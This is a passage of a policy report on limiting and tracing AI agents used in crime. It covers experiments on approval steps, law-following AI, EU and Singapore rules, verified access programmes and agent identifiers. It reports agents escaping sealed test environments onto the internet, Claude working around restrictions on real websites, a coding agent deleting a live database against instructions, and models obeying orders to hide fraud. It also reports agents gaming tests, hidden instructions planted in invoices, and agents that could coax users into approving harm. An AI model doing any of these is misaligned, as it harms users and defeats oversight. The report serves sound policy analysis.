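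A large percentage also doesn't show that AI caused anything. Nearly every ransomware gang uses email, but that doesn't mean email explains the growth of ransomware. To say that AI had increased the harm, a company would need to know how many attacks the same gangs would have carried out without it. Isolating the effect of autonomy would require knowing how many they would have carried out with the same AI and more supervision.

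### A study that could isolate autonomy

A better study would give the same agent the same tasks and change only its approval steps and authority. This is practical because, as Stein's point about configuration implies, researchers can often add or remove an approval step by changing a setting.

To study capture and unordered wrongdoing, researchers could simulate the company with the payments agent and give the agent thousands of invoices, some with hidden instructions and some with tempting shortcuts. They would randomly assign each batch of invoices to one of four versions of the agent. Two versions would have a bookkeeper who approves payments, and two wouldn't. In each pair, one version could pay up to 500 euros at a time and the other up to 10,000.

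The table shows three results that such a study might produce, with invented losses in euros per 100 invoices.

| What drives the harm | Low limit, approval | Low limit, no approval | High limit, approval | High limit, no approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly autonomy | 20 | 200 | 30 | 300 |
| Mainly authority | 20 | 20 | 300 | 300 |
| Autonomy combined with authority | 20 | 30 | 40 | 600 |

The first result would support the claim that risk rises with autonomy. The second would suggest that companies should focus on payment limits rather than approval steps. The third seems the most likely, because an unsupervised agent with little money can't lose much, and a person can stop a supervised one with a lot of money. If so, a statement about the risk of autonomy would be misleading unless it specified the agent's authority.

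The bookkeepers would have to be real people with a realistic workload, since someone who approves three payments in a laboratory will read them more carefully than someone who approves 300 a day. If an approval step reduced the share of runs that caused harm from 5% to 2%, researchers would need about 600 runs with the step and 600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The quickest attack on Zero Energy cost $50. At that price, the computing for all 1,200 runs would cost about $60,000, and paying the bookkeepers would probably cost more.

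Directed misuse needs a different experiment, because the person approving the agent's actions is the criminal. Researchers could hire professional security testers to direct agents against a simulated network, and vary how often the agent must stop for their approval. They would mainly measure successful break-ins per hour of the tester's work, to learn whether supervision raises an attacker's success rate enough to justify the time it takes.

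This experiment would also need a team defending the network. One reason to supervise an agent is to stop it from doing something likely to alert defenders, as one of the Aur0ra operators did when an agent kept guessing passwords. Without defenders, the unsupervised agents would face no consequences for being noticed, so they would seem more effective than they would be against a real company.

The researchers would also have to contain the agents. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents with internet access took action against real people. The institute resumed most testing only after it had tightened control of that access and begun monitoring runs in real time. These precautions could make an experiment less realistic, for instance by preventing an agent from looking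 up information that a real attacker would find online.

Companies could collect more realistic evidence about honest users. A business planning to remove an approval step could do so first in a few randomly chosen offices, record every task the agent carried out, and compare the losses with those in the other offices. This record would also provide the total number of tasks, which the incident registry lacks.

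These studies should report harm per day as well as harm per task. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in one task out of a hundred, with or without an approval step. If waiting for approval limits it to 100 tasks a day, it makes about one harmful mistake a day. If it can do 1,000 tasks a day without waiting, it makes about ten, even though the risk per task is the same.

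## Rules that limit what agents may do alone

Scholars, companies and governments are proposing and adopting limits on agents before experiments have isolated the effect of autonomy. The strictest proposal would bar developers from building fully autonomous agents. The mildest would let an agent decide freely but restrict its money, tools or internet access.

### A ban on full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues address their ban to developers. It covers agents that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", but permits semi-autonomous agents that people keep some control over. They call for new ways to verify that an agent stays within its intended limits and can't override them. They don't say in their main text who would enforce the ban.

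The ban's scope depends on the phrase about constraints. On Mitchell and colleagues' five-level scale, Claude Code and other coding agents in everyday use would count as fully autonomous. The narrower wording, which includes the phrase, would allow a coding agent that works inside a sealed test environment, because it stays within its constraints. This version is more realistic, but a developer could comply with it and still lose control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet from a test environment that had no direct internet access.

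Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of full autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they can imagine exceptions. An agent might work in an environment where its actions can't affect the outside world, or handle material so complex that human intervention would only add errors.

Even a well-enforced ban would do little about fraud. The personas on the fake dating apps and the models in Squire's furniture scam only had to chat, not write code.

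### Agents that refuse to break the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) would allow agents a lot of autonomy but require them to refuse illegal orders and use only legal means to carry out lawful ones. The paper contrasts such agents with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever that serves the user's interests. A henchman might still obey the law most of the time because getting caught would hurt its user, much as a drug smuggler might keep to the speed limit.

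In one hypothetical case, criminals tell an agent to find members of a cryptocurrency chat group who have just made large gains, and to extort them. The agent works out the real name of a 16-year-old, creates humiliating fake images of him and demands 90% of his holdings. An agent designed to follow the law would have refused the original instruction.

Earlier proposals of this kind involved translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues rely instead on current models' ability to read laws as written. Their proposal would give agents legal duties without making them legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) points to a parallel in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities that have no legal personality.

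Such a law could bind people who develop, possess, deploy or use an agent. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch rules for each group. For example, developers would have a duty to take reasonable care, and anyone who knowingly used an agent that isn't law-following would be liable. They doubt that penalties after the event would be enough, because misconduct can be hard to detect and governments often have immunity. In some high-stakes settings, an agent would therefore need a minimum test score before anyone could deploy it.

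The proposal is firmest about requiring this test for government agents. It is tentative about requiring it for private companies, since a licensing system could hold back innovation and restrict personal liberty. A milder option is to make developers publish which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably they follow them. The uncertainty about private use matters because private users commit most fraud and extortion.

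A test could resemble the one in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), in which a chief executive tells an agent to cover up fraud and violence. Each model faced the scenario ten times, and most usually obeyed. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed every time, DeepSeek v3.2 nine times and Grok-4 five times. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused, and Sonnet 4 sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities. Sonnet 3.5 is older than several of the models that obeyed, which suggests that refusal depends more on how a developer trains a model than on how capable the model is.

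Ten refusals are weak evidence for granting a licence, though. A model that obeyed illegal orders a quarter of the time would still refuse all ten in about one test out of 18. To be 95% confident that a model obeys fewer than one illegal order in 100, a regulator would need about 300 runs without a failure, and the result would apply only to orders like those in the test. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that agents tend to game measurements, so a model could score well without treating the law as binding. An agent that legally exploits loopholes would also pass the test. The paper quotes a scenario in which an AI system with all the world's financial information and laws pursues "maximum profit legally" and finds loopholes that people can't understand.

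For crime, the bigger difficulty is that legality often depends on facts an agent can't check. Breaking into a computer is lawful if its owner has agreed to a security test, and attackers commonly told the models they had this permission. A law-abiding agent that believed them would carry out the attack, while one that refused whenever it couldn't confirm permission would be useless to many honest testers. The agent would need reliable information about who its user is and what they are allowed to do, which better legal reasoning wouldn't provide.

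Agents that obey the law too strictly could also cause trouble. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that agents that always followed every rule would come close to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they support the law, as with traffic rules. An agent might also learn that men commit more violent crime and refuse requests from men that it would accept from women, which could breach discrimination law. The workshop's participants disagreed about whether the threat of lawsuits would be enough to control private companies. Doubters pointed out that insurance against cyberattacks doesn't seem to have improved companies' security.

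### Certificates for a maximum level of autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, instructions, tools and environment. A developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent never goes above the level claimed. The body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew it after changing the agent or its environment.

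Certificates would bind only developers who applied for them, unless a law or a customer required them. The renewal rule could still be useful. If the company with the payments agent gave it a new tool for editing suppliers' bank details, the certificate would lapse, and someone would have to consider what the agent could now do. But raising the payment limit from 10,000 euros to 10 million might not affect the certificate, because the bookkeeper would still approve every payment. Feng and colleagues recognise a related weakness. An agent that needs only one simple approval to do something dangerous may be about as risky as an agent that needs none.

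### Approval steps and limits on access

Most organisations that use agents have to decide what an agent may do before a person must approve. For ExxonMobil, Zheng and colleagues base this decision on whether an action can be undone. At the middle of the company's five levels of allowed autonomy, an agent can carry out a job with several steps, but a person must approve each action unless someone can undo it or limit the harm in another way. One level higher, people set the goal and the limits in advance and approve nothing while the agent works. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to stay at the middle level or below. The company's own teams must follow the rule, and reviewers check compliance through a risk questionnaire and an approval process.

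A rule like this covers payments and deletions without listing them. A transfer to a stranger's account is hard to reverse, whereas a deleted file with a good backup is easy to restore. The rule works best when software outside the agent enforces it. If the coding agent on Replit had lacked permission to delete the live database, it couldn't have done so even when it ignored its instructions.

Limits on spending, tools and internet access are the mildest of these measures, since the agent still decides what to do within them. They are also the easiest to check, because an auditor can read a card limit or a list of permitted websites in a few minutes, without predicting how a model will behave.

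### What is in force or in draft

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a general legal duty to keep people in control of AI. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, override or reverse its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

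Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this requirement for police and border work. An agent could therefore work alone for hours and still comply, as long as a competent person could follow what it was doing and stop it.

Many of the agents involved in crime would fall outside the article. According to the National Law Review, the high-risk category includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and an agentic system is assessed as a whole. Paying a company's suppliers and booking a gym class don't appear to be on the list.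 For systems that are on it, oversight must also address "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which could include some crimes.

These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product legislation, such as the rules on medical devices.

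The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the Act covers agents but does not treat them as a separate category. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities apply to agents. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also count towards classifying it as a model with "systemic risk", whose developers have extra duties to manage risk. The Commission describes its thinking about agents as preliminary.

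*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) is more pessimistic, concluding that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. It advises developers to start with a complete list of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This list would mostly describe the agent's authority, which is easier to establish than its future behaviour.

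Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy, tools and data from the start, set checkpoints where a person must approve, and control which outside services the agent can reach, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from MDDI, the country's digital ministry. The agency behind the framework warns that people may over-trust an agent that has been reliable in the past, according to Fintech News Singapore. The framework therefore also recommends regular audits and real-time monitoring, as Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* explains. A version published in May 2026 covers agents in warehouses, delivery networks and public spaces, according to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*. Organisations can ignore this guidance without breaking the law.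 California's AB 316 is binding, but it deals with responsibility after harm and doesn't restrict what an agent may do.

AI companies have set some of the tightest limits for themselves. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The code ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. A payments agent that followed the code would leave a 14,000-euro invoice unpaid rather than split it in two to get around a payment limit. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

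OpenAI and Anthropic have cut off live internet access for some model training and testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company now trains its most advanced models without a live connection. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one gained limited internet access. Anthropic suspended live access in all its internal evaluations in October, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction. These measures limit the models' authority more than their autonomy, because the models can still work for hours without approval. The measures work only if the models can't get past the containment, and OpenAI now has its strongest models test it continually.

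### Criminals choose their own settings

One objection to all these rules is that criminals won't follow them. The extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025 had apparently turned off its confirmation prompts. ARTEX users choose which model to connect, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without supervision or retrain it to refuse fewer requests.

State attackers pose a similar problem. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, observe that laws such as the AI Act assume a commercial operator whom a government can regulate. They scored 11 operations attributed to states on how well the state could understand, predict, override, interrupt and audit its system. None reached their threshold for meaningful human control, though the weights and threshold are illustrative. A higher score wouldn't necessarily have helped the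 victims, because the person able to stop the system worked for the attacker. The paper's proposed treaty language would generally hold a state responsible for harm within the limits of what it authorised, even if no person chose the particular target.

One reply to the objection is that many known criminals used commercial services. The 2025 extortionist, GTG-1002 and the dating-app studio all used Claude, and the Aur0ra group used Cursor. The developers of these services could have built in limits that these users couldn't simply switch off. But the known cases may overstate how much criminals rely on commercial services, because attacks that run on downloaded models are much harder for any company to observe. The cases show that criminals use commercial models when they can, but they don't show what criminals would do if those models refused.

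Some operators would switch to open-weight models, but they might then commit fewer crimes. In the labour model, an operator whose agent breaks in and succeeds in 10% of attempts commits 50 crimes a year. If a weaker model halved the success rate, the total would fall to about 33. For an operator who had also automated most of the collecting, it would fall from 91 to about 48. If the open-weight model were just as good, the limit would achieve almost nothing.

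Much depends on where a limit sits.

| Where the limit sits | Dishonest user | Hijacked agent | Agent that does wrong unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's settings, such as an approval step | Can switch it off | Can stop the action if the approver checks properly | Can stop the action if the approver checks properly |
| Commercial model, such as training to refuse illegal orders | Must deceive the model or use another one | Helps if the model recognises the problem | Helps if the model recognises the problem |
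| Outside service, such as a bank's limit on transfers | Can't remove it, but may open more accounts | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |

The objection is strongest against the first row, and only for directed misuse. The owner of an agent that an outsider might capture has good reason to leave the approval step on, and so does a user who doesn't want the agent to break the law. The AI vendor that lost its keys to GTG-50020 needed a test environment that couldn't release working keys, whether or not the thieves obeyed a rule. For wrongdoing that nobody ordered, a check in the gym's booking software would have protected the stranger on the waiting list whatever settings Andrew had chosen.

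### What the limits cost

Approval steps use up people's attention. Suppose the payments agent makes 300 payments a day and a proper check takes 30 seconds. Checking them all would take two and a half hours, and the bookkeeper would soon start approving payments without checking them properly. If only the 15 riskiest payments needed approval, the checks would take less than eight minutes. Suppose those 15 include four-fifths of the bad payments, and the bookkeeper catches 90% of the bad payments among them, but only 30% of all bad payments when every payment needs approval. The bookkeeper would then catch 72% of all bad payments by checking only the 15, more than twice as many as by checking everything. Requiring more approvals can therefore make a company less safe, although the figures here are invented.

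Someone still has to decide which payments are risky. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are serious, and that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve dangerous ones. Fixed rules about a payment's amount and recipient avoid relying on the agent's judgement. The limit on the amount should apply to the total each supplier receives, or the agent could split a large payment into small ones.

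Limits also make agents less useful, which gives people a reason to avoid the limits. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that every law-following constraint makes it harder for users to achieve their goals, and they expect some customers to choose "henchmen", agents willing to break the law for them, if these are on sale. An agent that had to consult a lawyer about every legal question would be safer but slow. Spending caps reduce usefulness less, because the agent runs at full speed until it reaches one.

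The most serious drawback may be that these rules delay defenders, who follow them while attackers ignore them. If an alert arrives at 11 pm and the only person who can approve a response starts work at 8 am, the attacker has nine hours, and some ARTEX intrusions needed less than three to gain privileged access. At weekends the wait could be much longer. A blanket rule that agents need permission for serious actions would therefore conflict with the FBI's advice to automate the first steps of containment.

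ExxonMobil's reversibility rule would avoid most of this conflict. A security agent could disconnect a laptop or cancel a password on its own at two in the morning, because a technician can restore either one later. It would need a person's approval to wipe a server that had no backup.

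## Controlling access to agents and tracing their users

An approval step does not stop an operator who can switch it off. AI providers and governments can instead control who may use an agent, or make its users easier to trace after a crime, without limiting its autonomy. Both approaches work best when a company runs the model on its own computers, because it can then see every request and refuse to answer.

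### Detecting and banning criminals

Anthropic uses automated checks and human investigation to find criminals. Guru and colleagues explain that software on Anthropic's most capable models blocks clearly prohibited requests, such as requests to develop ransomware, as soon as they arrive. Investigators look for patterns across many requests and ban the accounts involved.

Anthropic also shares what it learns with authorities and other companies. In the dating-app case, it told Apple and Google how the apps had hidden features from app store reviewers, and alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio used. Otherwise the studio could have moved its personas to another model. Anthropic also receives information from outside. A tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, led it to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

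A banned user can open another account. For example, Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. The accounts were used for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic therefore tries to identify suspicious accounts run by the same organisation and ban them together. It can also require proof of identity from users who show signs of reselling access or working from an unsupported country.

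Stolen API keys are harder to deal with, because a ban also cuts off the genuine customer. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks. Content checks still work, since a request for ransomware looks the same whichever key is used, but identity checks verify the customer rather than the attacker. A key that expired after seven days would have given the attacker a week at most, unless they could also steal its replacement. In September, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) published final guidelines on protecting access tokens, which attackers can misuse in much the same way.

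### Verified access to the strongest models

Checking the content of requests can block honest users, because criminals and honest security testers often ask for the same thing. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of every 100,000 security requests are malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of these and 2% of the honest ones. It would block 95 malicious requests and 1,998 honest ones, so about 95% of the blocked requests would be honest. After Claude Opus 4.7 was released, users complained that its safeguards blocked harmless requests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*.

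A provider that knows who its users are can relax the filter for some of them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, but vetted security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. The rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
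|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing programs that exploit flaws | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None, because the US government helps with each review |

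Individuals need a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that apply for the two higher tiers must also confirm that they carry out background checks and control their staff's devices. No tier allows extortion or mass destruction of data. Most members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

This makes it harder to get help by falsely claiming to be a security tester. But the programme verifies testers, not each test, so a dishonest member could still direct the model at a company that hadn't agreed to be tested. Anthropic would then at least have the member's name and usually a record of the activity.

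Verified companies also become attractive targets for thieves such as GTG-50020, which hoped to reach an unreleased Claude model through other companies. Members of the programme must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

Anthropic was even stricter with its Mythos models. In April 2026 it gave only about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the model had turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in 15 countries.

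The restriction was meant to give defenders time to fix flaws before similar models reached criminals, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that it did. From August, more customers could use Mythos 5's results but couldn't give the model instructions. A company can have the model scan the company's code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but can't ask it to write an attack.

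Some evidence suggests that such safeguards deter people. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, which has stronger safeguards than Anthropic's older models. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another US company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. One company's restrictions may therefore just lead determined users to switch to less restricted models.

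### The cost to honest researchers

Independent researchers can apply only for Defense Access, however good their record, so they can't get the tier meant for writing exploits. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days. In the meantime, they may have to confirm a flaw by hand or leave it unreported, which also harms the people who use the software.

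Keeping vulnerabilities secret can add to the harm. Anthropic at first required Glasswing members to keep their findings confidential. It relaxed the rule after critics said it could leave smaller organisations exposed, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

The US government imposed a much broader restriction in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Turner, *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders*). Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the move (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). They argued that it would hurt defenders more than attackers, and that other leading models also had the problem that prompted the order (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). Scientific American reports a comparison with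 the 1990s, when the US treated encryption products as munitions and later loosened many of the controls. By October, a newer version of Fable was generally available.

The letter's argument is strongest when attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. If they can't, a temporary restriction may do more good than harm, provided enough defenders have access to fix the flaws in the meantime.

### Following a payment back to a person

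Verification takes place before a crime. To find the user afterwards, investigators need a trail, and Chan and colleagues assess three measures that could provide one:

- An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's requests. It can show simply that an agent is involved, or exactly which one.
- Real-time monitoring means that software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can stop them.
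- Activity logs record what went into and came out of an agent, so that investigators can reconstruct events later.

Suppose 9,000 euros from a fraud victim arrive in a bank account that is three days old, and an agent immediately asks the bank to send the money to a cryptocurrency exchange. If everything worked, the investigation might go like this:

1. The bank's monitoring software notices the pattern and pauses the payment.
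2. The bank reads the identifier on the request, which names the company running the agent and gives a code for that agent.
3. The company looks up the code in its records, which list the agent's tools, permissions and user.
4. The company's logs show whether the user ordered the payment, an outsider's hidden instructions caused it, or the agent did it unasked.
5. The police use the account's identity check or payment details to find the user.

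The fourth step could matter a great deal in court, because it helps to distinguish a criminal from the owner of a hijacked agent.

Tracing an agent to its user can fail at several points. For example, a criminal who runs the agent on his own computer can leave out the identifier and have the agent use the bank's website as a person would, and investigators then have no AI company to ask about him.

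If the criminal bought access from a reseller, the AI company's records lead to the reseller. Some resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, so even the reseller's name may be false. When a criminal uses a stolen key, the records lead to the key's innocent owner. A foreign AI company may know who the user is but refuse to tell the police. Even a genuine identity check can point to the wrong person. GTG-50020, for example, tricked people into completing checks and then took over the result.

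The bank's pause works in all these cases. The victim might get the money back even if nobody learns who ran the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest banks could go further by turning away agents without a trusted identifier, or by requiring proof of a human identity for risky actions. They acknowledge agents might fake or steal the identity documents.

### Standards for identifying agents

A bank can't rely on identifiers until companies agree on how to issue and check them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), proposes a project to show how businesses could issue and check identifiers using existing standards. One such standard is OAuth, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account. The company with the payments agent could give the agent its own credentials, link them to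 the bookkeeper, and cancel them without locking the bookkeeper out.

One difficult question in the paper is which permissions to give an agent. Security staff normally give a program only the permissions it needs, but they may not know in advance what an agent will need. Other questions are how to log an agent's actions so that nobody can alter the record, and how to link each action to a person's authorisation.

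The paper received more than 600 formal responses, but the project was still at the planning stage in November 2026, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has meanwhile started a series of articles on the subject, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The intelligence official Doug Cossa said the US government doesn't yet have a unified way to identify agents across its agencies (*US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, PYMNTS, 2026).

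NIST's project would start with agents inside businesses and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later, so it could help with capture and unordered wrongdoing well before it did much about a fraudster's own agent. Chan and colleagues suggest learning from Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free security certificates to websites, but fraudulent websites can get those certificates too. An identifier helps find a criminal only if someone has checked who is behind the agent.

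### The loss of privacy

An agent that reads its owner's email, pays their bills and books their medical appointments leaves a detailed record of their life. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or AI companies could use such records for unjustified surveillance. Agents may be easier to watch than people because the agents' activity passes through a few companies.

Anthropic's investigations show that a provider can see users' requests in detail. Anthropic found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude. One customer had asked for analysis of surveillance footage of a particular person, and another had revealed working passwords for several companies' systems. Both thought they were using Moonshot's own model.

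Real-time monitoring is less intrusive than logging because software can check a request and then discard it, but it can't help with a crime that nobody recognises at the time. Logs can also be deleted too soon. Victims of romance baiting may take weeks to realise what has happened, and Chan and colleagues cite a Google service that kept its logs for only 72 hours.

Chan and colleagues propose collecting more information about riskier activities. US commodity regulators similarly collect identifying details from traders above a certain size. A system for agents could keep a lasting record of their bank transfers but not their restaurant searches, and could require investigators to convince an independent adjudicator before seeing a name. Criminals could try to stay below the threshold by splitting payments, but that risk seems preferable to recording everything that honest people's agents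 do.

### Models on a criminal's own machine

Most of these measures fail when a criminal downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately.

| Measure | Effect on a privately run model | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Bans and blocked requests | None, because there is no account | Bans on other services the criminal uses |
| Verified access | None | Restrictions on stronger models |
| Agent identifiers | The criminal can omit or fake them | Banks and websites can refuse agents without trusted ones |
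| Real-time monitoring | No AI company sees the requests | Banks, websites and victims can monitor their own systems |
| Activity logs | The criminal can delete them | Logs kept by banks, websites and victims |

The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest commercial ones. This gap matters most for difficult break-ins, where being one generation behind can make a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded in the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra always did. The gap matters much less for fraud, where an agent may only need to hold a convincing conversation.

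The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some researchers thought smaller, openly available models could already do much of what Mythos could. Distillation can narrow the gap further. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba's distillation campaign. It says a copied model can gain dangerous cyber abilities without inheriting Claude's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from distilling its models, but its concern about safeguards is reasonable.

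Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could look for very large deployments of agents and ask their users for proof of safeguards. Criminals rarely need deployments that large. The quickest attack on the institute's hardest network used about $50 of computing, and the ShinyHunters affiliate searched 1.8 million apps with ten rented machines. Because a handful of companies dominate the market, looking for operations that small would mean monitoring a large part of society.

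Defences on victims' systems are more promising because they work whichever model the attacker uses. Anthropic found that none of the cyber operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. Jason Bilnoski, an FBI cyber official, similarly said in CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* that the measures that would have stopped past attacks will also stop those of the next 18 months. These measures include multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Organisations have known about them for years, but many still don't use them. A colleague of Bilnoski's added that installing security fixes once a quarter is no longer enough.

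### The FBI's strategy

In its September 2026 cyber strategy, the FBI says AI shortens the time an intrusion takes and makes attacks easier for less skilled people. The strategy doesn't propose controls on who may use agents or a way to identify those users. Its section on AI is about the FBI's own plans to use the technology to sort large datasets, analyse malware, decide which victims to notify first and help work out who is behind an attack. The bureau also wants to adopt agents quickly, with people reviewing their work, and to use AI tools to deceive attackers where appropriate.

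The rest of the strategy is relevant when the trail leads abroad. The FBI prefers to make arrests, but recognises that some countries shelter criminals. It therefore also judges its success by whether it has shut down their servers, seized their money and dismantled their tools. None of this requires an arrest or knowing which model the criminals used.

The FBI also works with banks to freeze fraudulent transfers, which helps return hundreds of millions of dollars to victims each year. That is a small share of the more than $20 billion in losses people reported in 2025.
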